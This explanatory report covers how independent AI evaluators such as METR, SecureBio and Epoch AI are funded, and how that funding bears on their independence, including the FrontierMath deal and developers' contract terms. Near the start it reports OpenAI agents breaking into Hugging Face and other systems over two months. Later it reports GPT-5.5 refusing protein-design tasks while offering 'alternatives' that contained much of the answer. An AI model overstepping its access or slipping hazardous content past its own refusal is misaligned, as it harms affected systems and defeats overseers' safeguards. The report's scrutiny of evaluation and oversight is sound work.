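In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR proposed that independent researchers lead investigations of such incidents, or at least review them in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted these researchers to have broad access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. This access was meant to help them find out why the agents had misbehaved as well as what they had done.

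A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research carried out the investigation, which METR lists among its unpaid work. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI dictated the terms. OpenAI limited the investigation to the week of the attack on Hugging Face, although the agents had been hacking other systems for two months, and allowed the researchers into its San Francisco offices for only a few days. OpenAI's own technical report covered the whole two months in less depth.

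The published report nevertheless ran to 91 pages, and The Indian Express called it the most comprehensive account so far, with alarming new details. So an unpaid evaluator was able to publish findings that embarrassed a developer it relied on for access. It helped that the attack was already public, because OpenAI had to explain itself to Hugging Face, Congress and its customers, and an outside investigation made its explanation more believable. OpenAI would have had much less reason to invite METR in if nobody had known about the incident.

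OpenAI controlled the scope of the investigation, which can shape a report as much as a right to edit it. A developer that chooses one week out of eight for investigators to examine can keep whatever they would have found in the other seven out of the report without editing it. Readers can also overlook a narrow scope more easily than a redaction, because no blacked-out passage shows that something is missing.

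By October, METR had obtained better publication terms from Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the agreement on embedded evaluation does not let Anthropic veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers published. METR's donations probably helped it get these terms, since an organisation with $71 million in commitments can afford to turn down a bad agreement. The events of the summer probably helped too, because they left developers in greater need of an evaluator that people trusted.

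### Why METR tests for loss of control

METR concentrates on loss of control, the risk that capable AI systems will pursue aims that conflict with people's interests and that people won't be able to stop them. It measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can finish on their own, how much of AI research they can automate, and whether they can escape monitoring. It does little work on risks from biological weapons, which SecureBio tests for, or on everyday harms such as discrimination and bad medical advice.

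Some of METR's donors share this interest, including Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both back work on risks to humanity's survival. In its 2025 appeal, METR described two of its three areas of work in terms of loss of control. An evaluator that depends on such donors would find it hard to drop the subject, even if its researchers came to believe that fraud or surveillance was more urgent.

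But METR seems to have chosen the subject first and then found donors who cared about it. Barnes was studying whether AI systems could act dangerously on their own before METR became a separate organisation, and long before it raised $17 million. The members of The Audacious Project have much wider interests, and in the same year as Canary they supported school meals, research into new uses for existing drugs and a team of forensic anthropologists in Argentina. Their money for Canary also covered more than loss of control, since RAND focused mainly on people misusing AI while METR studied what AI agents could do by themselves. The European AI Office, a public body, also pays METR to help with methods of assessing loss of control.

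METR's donors don't appear to have changed its research, but they have helped it grow much faster than evaluators of other risks that have no comparable supporters. A group that tests chatbots for bad advice on benefits claims, for example, might do excellent work and never receive $71 million. The amount of independent testing for any particular risk therefore depends partly on whether rich people worry about it.

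### Donors' interests and donors' patience

Donors who fear a catastrophe might prefer alarming results, and might stop giving to an organisation that kept finding nothing to worry about. METR has some incentive to impress them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for donors, says that no earlier independent assessment of catastrophic AI risks was as rigorous as the Frontier Risk Report. The Frontier Risk Report's own summary is more modest and says that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

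METR's published results do not always support alarm about AI, though. One of its best-known studies, an experiment with experienced software developers, found that they overestimated how much AI tools helped them. People who expect AI to transform the economy soon would not have hoped for that result, but METR presents the study on its donation page as an example of what donations can achieve.

Critics have also raised the opposite worry, that donors might want METR to go easy on a developer. In September 2026 the Substack author Kevin Bass claimed that wealth from Anthropic shares indirectly supports METR. Protos reported the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* but did not verify it. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit. Bass argues that the stake helps fund their foundation, Good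 Ventures, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and that these in turn support METR. Forbes estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which could have been worth over $7 billion at the company's May valuation.

Moskovitz said the shares were entirely in the foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. METR does not name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving among its supporters, although its list ends with "many others". Nothing in Protos' account suggests that a donor asked METR to soften a finding.

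Bass's claim does point to a gap in the rule as worded on METR's donation page. An Anthropic employee with a few thousand dollars in shares isn't allowed to donate, but the page doesn't mention foundations that own billions of dollars' worth. In the conflict policy that Protos quotes, METR says only that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". A firm limit on donors with large holdings in AI companies would be more convincing, though it might be hard to apply because many wealthy people and foundations now own such shares through investment funds.

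Having a wide range of donors makes METR somewhat less dependent on any one of them. Its supporters include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. METR doesn't publish how much each donor gives, so outsiders can't tell whether the largest supplies 10% of its income or 60%. A fall in technology shares could also lead several donors to cut their giving at the same time, because some of the individuals made their money in technology, such as Dylan Field, who co-founded the design software company Figma.

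Donors can lose interest for other reasons, such as a new cause, a change of leadership or a belief that governments have taken over the job. This is less of a danger to METR than it was at the end of 2024, when it had about eight months' spending in reserve. According to Business Standard, Barnes said that METR's problem was finding enough researchers, not funding. But each researcher it hires at a salary that competes with developers' pay adds to the amount it will have to raise when its current funding commitments run out.

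## Grant programmes that pay for evaluations and benchmarks

Few evaluators can raise money on METR's scale. Smaller nonprofits that test AI and academics who build benchmarks often apply instead to grant programmes, which pay for work the funder wants to encourage.

### How a tester gets a grant

A programme usually opens with a call, a public notice of what the funder wants, who may apply and by when. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, opened a call in February 2025 for better tests of AI models' abilities. It offered between $200,000 and $5 million per grant and accepted proposals until April from universities, companies, nonprofits and individuals.

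Reviewers then choose between the proposals, and most applicants may get nothing. The AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropists jointly fund, chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals in its latest round. Grantees normally have to report on their progress and spending, and when the money runs out, they have to compete again. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires a new application for every round and warns that past support doesn't guarantee more, partly because its reviewers change.

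These grants are small compared with the cost of running an evaluator. The AI Safety Fund's 11 winners shared a little over $5 million, an average of roughly $455,000 each. An evaluator with 20 employees and costs of $550,000 a month would spend the average grant in about 25 days. A grant to build a benchmark also tends to end once the benchmark exists, although somebody still has to run it on the new models that developers release.

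### Coefficient Giving's two calls

Coefficient Giving's earlier call asked for benchmarks that measure how well AI agents do consequential real-world tasks. It closed in July 2024 after funding $25 million in grants. Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University* page records $863,143 for a team under the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan to measure how well models can do AI research. Its *Cambridge in America* page records $517,693 over two years for researchers at Cambridge to test agents on data science.

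Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* focused on global catastrophic risks. It asked for benchmarks of AI abilities relevant to those risks, work on the science of evaluation, and ways to give outsiders access to developers' models. A week before the deadline, the foundation had many strong benchmark proposals but still wanted more on the other two subjects.

This is to be expected if researchers propose projects they can finish. An academic can build a benchmark using commercially available models and publish a paper about it. Better access to unreleased models depends on the developers, and Coefficient Giving worried that such access would become harder to get as developers tightened their security.

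A funder may also change its strategy while applicants wait. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving closed a call for proposals on AI and forecasting. Less than three weeks later, according to its *Request for Proposals*, it was winding down its forecasting programme and expected to support fewer projects than it had announced. It promised to finish reviewing the proposals, but some applicants had presumably spent weeks on work the foundation no longer wanted.

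### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants, and in 2025 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, paid for all of them. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recommendations totalling $34.33 million.

Twelve advisers assessed the applications. For each applicant, an adviser estimated how much good an extra dollar would do at different levels of funding. For example, the first $200,000 might keep a small evaluator open, while the next $200,000 might only pay for a better office. Tallinn similarly estimated how useful it would be to let each adviser direct more of his money. Software used both sets of estimates to propose grants, and Tallinn could make some final adjustments.

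A round takes six to eight months, which is a long wait for an organisation with little money in reserve. The fund therefore makes smaller advances, called speculation grants, and most recipients get the money within a month of approval.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total grants vary a lot from year to year. The rounds listed in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to about $42 million for 2023 and $24 million for 2024. The total rose to $35 million in 2025, including some extra advances. For 2026 the fund estimated $20 million to $40 million, a range too wide for testers to plan around. That estimate includes $6 million to $12 million for separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

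In 2025 the fund also introduced matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from somebody else. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies how to defeat AI safeguards, was recommended for $919,000, of which $719,000 was a matching pledge. To collect the full pledge, FAR.AI would have to raise another $719,000 if the match were one to one, or about $180,000 if it were four to one. Matching pledges also made up $928,000 of the $1.13 million for Palisade Research, which tests whether AI systems resist human control, and most of METR's smaller award.

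Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund can ask for a matching pledge, and the fund's software gives them extra weight if they do. According to the fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, the pledges are meant to bring in a wider range of donors and make recipients more independent. The pledges are not legally binding, and recipients lose whatever they have not matched by the deadline.

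The rules make it fairly easy to satisfy a pledge without finding a new donor. A gift counts even if another foundation promised it before the pledge, as long as the money arrives afterwards, and even if the donor has never heard of the pledge. Applicants can exclude their regular donors from the match, but they don't have to. A tester with one other large funder may therefore collect the match and still have only two funders.

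### Who chooses the AI Safety Fund's grantees?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with philanthropic partners. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the partners as Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The fund began with over $10 million, but the published total doesn't show how much came from the four companies.

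At first the Meridian Institute, rather than the developers, managed the AI Safety Fund's money, and an earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's page described this management as independent. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum, the developers' industry body, took over. A notice on the fund's website presented the change as an improvement because of the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers".

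Developers could therefore influence who gets the money, but it is harder to tell whether they have. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a rigorous review but does not name the reviewers or explain whether developers' staff could take part. It is also unclear which organisation chose the grantees, because the fund invited the proposals in late 2024, when it was under Meridian, and the Forum announced the winners in December 2025.

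A donor can also influence research through a programme's rules, without choosing the grantees. For its first round, in 2024, the AI Safety Fund approached researchers itself and limited grants to work on models that developers had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Most academics had no access to unreleased models anyway, but the rule meant that four of the richest AI companies could support independent evaluation without giving grantees access to those models.

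Testers who would refuse money from one developer may accept it from a pooled fund. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* rules out miscellaneous grants from organisations whose models Apollo evaluates. Apollo evaluates models made by two of the fund's donors, OpenAI and Anthropic, yet it was among the 11 winners, with a project on detecting scheming by AI agents. The grant doesn't clearly break the rule, because it came from the fund and not from either company, but that distinction is weaker now that the Forum manages the fund instead of Meridian.

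### Grants from a single developer

In 2024 Anthropic offered to pay outside organisations to develop new tests. According to *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, the company's highest priorities included tests for the danger levels in its safety policy, which cover hacking, weapons of mass destruction and models that operate on their own. It also wanted tests of discrimination and of models' abilities in languages other than English. Anthropic's staff would review proposals and help successful applicants improve their tests.

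Anthropic was largely paying for tools it needed, which is a sensible use of its money but not quite the same as supporting independent scrutiny. A company that decides which tests to develop can leave out those that would make it look bad. The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* noted that Anthropic had not made clear how it would share the results with the rest of the industry.

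In October 2026 Anthropic's page about the programme still listed no recipients or amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic spent, who received it or whether any of the tests led to an unwelcome finding. The three programmes described above have all disclosed more.

Anthropic has set clearer terms for a later programme, which offers $5 million for tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing. One example is how models treat people in distress whose need for help becomes obvious only over a long conversation. Anthropic promises that grantees will work "fully independently" and publish their tests for any developer to use. A grantee could therefore embarrass Anthropic in public, although Anthropic still picks the subject and supplies the models.

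The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, also plans to support independent testing. Its board is almost identical to the company's, so testers will have to decide whether its grants count as funding from an AI developer.

### SecureBio: a grantee that also works for developers

SecureBio has two divisions. One, Detection, looks for signs of new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. The other tests whether AI models could help somebody cause a pandemic. The table lists SecureBio's main known sources of income, except for two government contracts.

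| Payer | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, November 2024 | General support over three years | $4,000,000 |
| Open Philanthropy, February 2025 | Pandemic early warning | $3,430,000 |
| Open Philanthropy, March 2025 | Public dashboard of AI test results | $18,550 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | General support | $754,000 |
| AI Safety Fund | Virology benchmark; tests of AI agents | Not published separately |
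| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | Pandemic early warning | $17,200,000 |
| AI developers | Assessments and licences | Not published |

Most of the money with a published amount is for detecting outbreaks. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that the AI team tripled in size in 2025 and obtained a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, but it doesn't give the grant's value.

The AI team's best-known benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* lists it among the projects that the AI Safety Fund supported. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as why an experiment failed. The test includes methods that could be used for good or harm but leaves out openly hazardous material. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52% and outperformed every expert on the questions that expert had attempted.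 Open Philanthropy also paid SecureBio to compare models with experts working as a group, which is a fairer comparison because scientists seldom have to solve such problems alone.

Once grants have paid for the benchmarks to be built, SecureBio earns money from them. Mueller and Donoughe report that it licenses tests to several developers and has assessed models before release. In its principles for model assessment, SecureBio says it asks companies to cover the costs of some assessments and does others without payment. It never makes payment depend on the result. OpenAI covered the costs of the GPT-5.5 assessment. SecureBio's principles require it to disclose funding in every public report, but the version of its GPT-5.5 report posted in its newsletter does not name the funder.

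SecureBio did criticise the model in its report, however. In some protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 refused to help and then offered an "alternative" that contained much of the answer. It refused one task in every run but still scored points on it. SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan something dangerous remained a critical concern, though it found the refusals relatively robust in ordinary conversation. It published the report while the OpenAI Foundation was still considering the $17.2 million grant.

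SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* also criticized OpenAI's next model. After its limited release, the model refused only 66% of high-risk biological requests, compared with over 90% for the best models.

These reports are good evidence that SecureBio can publish findings that those who pay it would dislike. They don't rule out a gradual drift towards kinder wording, which people at SecureBio have called the more realistic danger. SecureBio says that the Foundation's grant can pay only for Detection, and that the AI team has its own leadership and budget. This makes direct pressure less likely, but both teams belong to one organisation, and its leaders would not want to lose a grant more than four times as large as any other in the table.

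SecureBio's safety work creates another conflict of interest. It has given developers training data and lists of dangerous topics, which several of them used to keep hazardous biology out of their models. This may have prevented more harm than any report, but SecureBio may later have to test protections it helped design.

### What SecureBio keeps secret

SecureBio doesn't publish three of its four main knowledge tests. It also withholds some questions from every outside organisation, including developers, so that it can check whether a model has memorised the others. Developers get overall scores without the solutions, which makes it harder for them to train a model to pass the tests.

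SecureBio also withholds results that could help an attacker. It decides what is too dangerous by using a list of requests it thinks models should refuse and by consulting academics, civil society groups and governments. In the GPT-5.5 report, for instance, it quoted the model's answers but replaced the harmful aim of the task with a placeholder. Developers may ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but may not use this to hide poor results.

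These redactions protect the public, not a company as most redactions that evaluators accept do. They still make SecureBio's work hard to check, because an outside scientist can't repeat a secret test or judge whether its questions measure the danger well. A funder can pay for a second team with clearance to see the questions, but few people have the necessary expertise.

### Which risks receive money

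The published lists lean towards catastrophic risks. Judging by their titles and the recipients' usual work, about four of the AI Safety Fund's 11 projects concern biology, three concern hacking, and most of the rest concern the behaviour or oversight of AI agents. The fund had also asked for proposals on synthetic content, such as fake images and recordings, but the topic appears in none of the titles.

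About 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money in 2025 went to work on AI and 7% to biosecurity. Much of the AI money paid for policy work, campaigning and theoretical research. FAR.AI, Palisade, METR and SecureBio together accounted for about $3.4 million, or a tenth of the total, much of it in matching pledges.

The fund had tried to broaden its interests by appointing three advisers to look for projects on fairness and three for projects on freedom. It expected each group to direct $2 million to $4 million, but the freedom advisers directed $14 million and the fairness advisers $1.8 million. Each adviser could assess any application, so these sums don't measure spending on freedom and fairness, but they do show that the freedom advisers had more influence on the grants. A laboratory at Cornell that works on responsible AI received $170,000, less than a sixth of Palisade's total.

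Tests for discrimination, bad advice and harm to users' mental health therefore depend more on other sources. Anthropic, whose products may cause such harm, is offering $5 million for wellbeing. That is more than the fairness advisers directed on behalf of a philanthropist who set out to support fairness.

### Do a few funders set the agenda?

Some funders support several of these organisations. Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants and contributed to the AI Safety Fund. Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation support both the AI Safety Fund and METR, and Epoch AI also lists Schmidt Sciences as a funder. SecureBio has grants from all three main programmes, but this protects it less than three unrelated funders would, because two of the programmes might have less to give if Tallinn lost interest in biology.

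Funders can reply that they have tried to share control. Tallinn relies on advisers with different views, including the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises AI developers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends projects that other donors could fund beyond the amount Tallinn was willing to give. According to Granted AI, a grants directory, Coefficient Giving's AI fund receives money from more than 20 philanthropists as well as Good Ventures.

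These efforts bring more people into the decisions, but they do less to broaden the sources of money. Tallinn still decides how far to trust each adviser. Donors who follow his fund's recommendations are also likely to share its view of which risks matter, so they may add to the fund's influence instead of balancing it.

Funders do not fully dictate what researchers do. Coefficient Giving asked for work on access but got mostly benchmarks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund set aside money for fairness, but its advisers directed less there than the fund had expected. SecureBio also earns some income that no philanthropist controls from developers and governments, including through a three-year European contract.

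Funders influence which organisations survive. A researcher who studies pandemics can apply to several programmes, while one who studies discrimination has few options. Philanthropists who worry about catastrophes are not to blame, since they have no duty to fund everything. But the imbalance will probably last until other funders arrive or a pooled fund with broader aims replaces some of these programmes.

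## Epoch AI and FrontierMath: a benchmark paid for by a developer

Epoch AI gets most of its funding from grants, but OpenAI paid for its best-known product, FrontierMath. The benchmark is a set of original mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days. When Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, few people knew that OpenAI owned the problems and could read most of the solutions.

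### What OpenAI bought

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, and Epoch then approached several possible funders before agreeing terms with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the deal. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It also received the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50 problems. Epoch withheld those solutions so that it could test models on problems whose answers no developer had seen. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

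Epoch hasn't published the price. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from January 2025, used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million to build. The commenter assumed about 1,000 problems, more than three times as many as OpenAI commissioned, so the actual cost may be lower.

OpenAI later commissioned another 50 research-level problems, called Tier 4, and the original 300 became Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the exact division of access to the problems, excluding 12 that are public.

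| Part | What OpenAI can see | What Epoch withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (290 problems) | Every problem and 237 solutions | 53 solutions |
| Tier 4 (48 problems) | 28 problems and their solutions | 20 problems and their solutions |

### How the funding came out

Before the announcement on 7 November 2024, Epoch asked OpenAI for permission to name the company, but OpenAI didn't agree until shortly before it presented its o3 model on 20 December. The first four versions of Epoch's paper on the benchmark therefore don't mention OpenAI. A few hours before the presentation, Epoch added a sentence to the paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", but didn't disclose there that OpenAI owned the problems or had seen the solutions. At the presentation, OpenAI claimed that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems, while earlier models had managed less than 2%, according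 to Fortune (2025).

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about OpenAI's funding of the benchmark or its access to the problems. They had signed non-disclosure agreements and avoided email and shared online editors to keep the problems from leaking. In January a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that contributors had been working for OpenAI without knowing it. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing who was paying and what OpenAI could see, and that Epoch should have made openness with contributors "a non-negotiable part of our agreement".

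The contract explains only part of the secrecy. Epoch AI acknowledged soon afterwards that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, as long as it didn't name the company. It told only some of them. Some mathematicians would not knowingly have helped an AI developer, and others might have asked for more money, since people often accept less from a nonprofit than from OpenAI.

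### Did OpenAI's access affect its scores?

Nobody disputes that Epoch and OpenAI kept the funding secret, or that OpenAI could see most of the test. There is much less evidence that OpenAI used this access to improve its scores.

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the problems, but only verbally. Several commenters urged Epoch to get the promise in writing, but Epoch's later clarification doesn't mention the promise. Even under a written ban on training, OpenAI could test dozens of experimental models on the problems and keep whichever methods raised the score, without training any model on an answer. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied this too, saying that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". The dates make his denial fairly plausible, because Epoch seems to have started building the benchmark only around September 2024,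 but outsiders can't verify what he said.

Epoch had not yet independently checked OpenAI's 25% figure. Besiroglu's apology implied that the holdout set already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said Epoch was still developing it. According to The Decoder, Glazer believed OpenAI's figure but couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that even the finished holdout would be weaker than Glazer had suggested, because OpenAI would own the problems and see everything except Epoch's solutions. OpenAI had enough money to pay mathematicians to work out the answers.

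In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it scored around 10%. BusinessGhana reported that the 25% probably came from a version that used more computing power. A smaller model, o3-mini, scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch's possible explanations, which include OpenAI using more computing power and better supporting software. Epoch added that it lacked "full insight into their methods".

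These gaps show how much a developer can raise its score by choosing the test conditions, even without access to the answers. They are poor evidence of cheating, because a model that had memorised the solutions should have done well whoever ran the test.

Comparing the two groups of problems is a better test for leaks. If OpenAI's models had benefited from the solutions, they should do worse on problems whose solutions Epoch AI had withheld. On Tiers 1–3, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems with solutions available to OpenAI and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 55% of the withheld problems and 25% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. Tiers 1–3 have only 53 withheld solutions, so a gap there would have to be about 15 percentage points to be unlikely to arise by chance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5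 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never received.

So the scores show no clear sign of a leak, though a small one could easily go unnoticed. The comparison also can't settle what happened with o3, because these models came after it.

Errors in the problems turned out to be a larger and better documented threat to the scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Those errors could distort any developer's results, and Epoch had been publishing scores on the faulty set for well over a year. Its client list includes a 2026 "FrontierMath Data Audit" for OpenAI, so OpenAI may have paid for some of the repairs.

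### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access to data before they agreed to take part, and to disclose both publicly. Its web pages reporting FrontierMath scores now include a notice about OpenAI's funding and exclusive access. Epoch also publishes a list of its funders and clients, though it may leave out clients that paid less than $30,000.

Epoch withheld 20 of the Tier 4 problems completely, which answers Romer's objection for that part of the benchmark. Some risk remains because Epoch has to send the problems to OpenAI's computers whenever it tests an OpenAI model on them.

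FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, is more independent of AI developers than the original FrontierMath. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, paid for the pilot of 14 problems, and Epoch alone owns the benchmark. Anyone can read the questions and try them on a model. Epoch sells access to the verifiers, the programs that check whether a proposed solution works. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* commits it to selling this access to everyone on the same terms, with no exclusive deals. Buyers must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem if a verifier accepts a solution, and they share the right to publish it.

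By November 2026 only OpenAI had bought access. Epoch no longer needs OpenAI's permission to show the benchmark to others, but OpenAI still helps pay for its expansion. OpenAI's advantage from this seems modest. In August, Epoch provisionally credited AI with solving one of the problems after a report from a researcher at Anthropic, which had not bought the verifiers.

The original arrangement still affects OpenAI's competitors. Google DeepMind paid Epoch to test its AI co-mathematician, a system of AI agents for mathematical research, on Tier 4. Since Google wasn't allowed to see the problems, Epoch's staff typed them into the system and collected the answers themselves. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Google's developers could not observe the system as it worked. It solved 23 of the 48 problems, a record at the time. Google therefore had a stricter test than OpenAI, which owns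 the benchmark and had already seen 28 of those problems. But Google ran its system without a limit on computing, while Epoch's standard test stops a model after a million tokens. The record therefore isn't directly comparable with scores from that test.

### Who pays Epoch now

Epoch AI (2026) reports that it raised $10.3 million in 2025 and spent $5 million, with 21 full-time staff. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the amounts of most donations of $70,000 or more. Those amounts total about $50 million since 2022, including almost $48 million from Coefficient Giving. The largest grant, $22.7 million for general support, arrived in October 2026.

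At its 2025 rate of spending, Epoch could run for four and a half years on that grant alone. But its spending grew by 70% in 2025, and if that growth continued, a grant of this size would cover only 2027 and about four months of 2028. Epoch's income is therefore fairly secure as long as a single foundation remains interested, but Epoch would have great difficulty replacing that foundation.

Companies and governments pay Epoch for particular projects. Google DeepMind commissioned tests of its models and a report on how AI might develop by 2030. xAI paid for an assessment of Grok 4's mathematical ability. Epoch has also advised the European AI Office, the British government and two investment firms, Bridgewater and Sequoia.

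Epoch doesn't publish what these clients pay, but the total is probably small compared with its grants. The donations it lists for 2025 come to almost $10 million, which would leave less than $0.4 million of that year's income for all 13 commissioned projects, Schmidt Sciences and smaller donors. This estimate is rough because Epoch may have spread some of the larger grants over several years.

If the fees are that small, Epoch could probably survive without any one developer. It turned to OpenAI for funding in 2024 because it wanted to build an expensive benchmark, FrontierMath, and it accepted secrecy as a condition.

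Epoch says that before taking on a client, it considers whether the client makes important decisions about AI, whether Epoch will learn something from the project and the client, and whether it can publish the results with full editorial independence. It makes exceptions to publication, for example when it advises governments on sensitive subjects. It also tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors don't subsidise companies.

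These are sensible questions, but they leave Epoch a lot of discretion. It doesn't limit the share of its income that comes from developers, and its rules don't stop it from testing the models of companies that pay it for other work. The FrontierMath deal would have passed most of the questions, since Epoch was always free to publish scores that embarrassed OpenAI, and did so with o3. Epoch's current commitment to disclose sponsorship and data access would have ruled out the secrecy around the deal.

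Epoch also invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI companies, as part of a wider portfolio. It argues that if AI advanced quickly, the gains would give it more to spend when its work would matter most. But the investments also give Epoch, which publishes widely read measurements of AI progress, a financial interest in that progress, even if a small one.

### Why mathematics is easier to sell than safety

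A safety evaluation produces a report on whether a particular model has problems its developer would rather not find. Much of the report's value depends on outsiders trusting that the tester would have published bad news. A benchmark, by contrast, is a tool the buyer can reuse. A developer with its own copy can test every experimental version of a model and learn which changes help, without ever disclosing the failures. Commenters on the LessWrong post thought this kind of private testing was much more useful to OpenAI than an occasional score from Epoch.

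Developers can also use benchmarks for advertising. OpenAI used FrontierMath to introduce o3, and Google announced its record score in a paper about its own system. The scores were more impressive because an outside nonprofit had set the questions. A high score on a mathematics test is good news for the developer, whereas a high score on a test of whether a model can help build a weapon may delay a launch or require expensive safeguards. Developers do pay for dangerous-capability tests, but they have fewer reasons to do so and little reason to publicize the results.

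Epoch's commercial work consists largely of mathematics tests, forecasts and advice to investors. Companies such as Vals AI sell benchmarks for particular industries. In Epoch's list of funders, the clearest example of work on a specific danger is a project to track AI models used in biology. A donor, Sentinel Bio, paid for it with two grants totalling $165,000.

Tests of ability can also help people who worry about safety. METR paid Epoch AI to develop a benchmark of long software tasks, which are directly relevant to how much AI agents can do without supervision. Google DeepMind commissioned research from Epoch on how to compare scores from different benchmarks. Rohin Shah, a researcher there, told Epoch that his team was trying to extend the method to forecast dangerous capabilities, though he wasn't yet sure the team would use it.

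## OpenAI and Anthropic as paying customers

A developer that pays for an outside safety evaluation of its product usually has some say in how much of the evaluation the public sees. OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with testers in November 2025. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic were both negotiating new terms because they had promised to let evaluators work inside their offices.

### OpenAI's standard terms

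OpenAI pays outside evaluators to run their own tests on a model, outside reviewers to check the company's methods, and outside specialists to try the model on problems from their field. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked specialists to work through biological scenarios with a version that would answer any request, and to score how much its advice could help an expert compared with a novice.

OpenAI promises that "No payment is ever contingent on the results of a third party assessment", which rules out paying a bonus for a favorable report or refusing to pay for an unfavorable one. OpenAI still decides what to have tested and how much to pay. It gives no rates, so outsiders can't judge how much an evaluator would lose if OpenAI stopped hiring it.

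OpenAI can also pay in credit for using its models. Credit is less useful than money to a small evaluator whose main expense is researchers, because an evaluator paid only in credit needs other funding for salaries.

OpenAI writes that "we review and approve publications" to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. The contract extracts attached to the same post require written approval but don't limit refusals to these narrow grounds, set a deadline for an answer or provide for an appeal, though the full contracts may. A tester and a developer could also dispute a paper's accuracy, because they can agree on what a model wrote but disagree about whether it was trying to deceive anyone.

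The extracts also make whatever the tester produces confidential. In some contracts OpenAI apparently owns this work and licenses it back to the tester, who may use it for research and teaching but not commercially. An evaluator that built a good hacking test under such a contract might therefore be unable to sell it to Google. If every client has to pay for new tests, a small evaluator will find it harder to spread its costs across clients and to depend less on its first big customer.

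In one extract, apparently from a different kind of agreement, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. By then, most people will have switched to newer models.

OpenAI has approved substantial reports under these terms, including METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on the earlier o1. SecureBio's criticism of GPT-5.5 also became public, so OpenAI evidently doesn't block everything unwelcome. But the published reports can't show how often it has refused permission, or what testers left out before they submitted a draft.

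### What developers disclose about their testers

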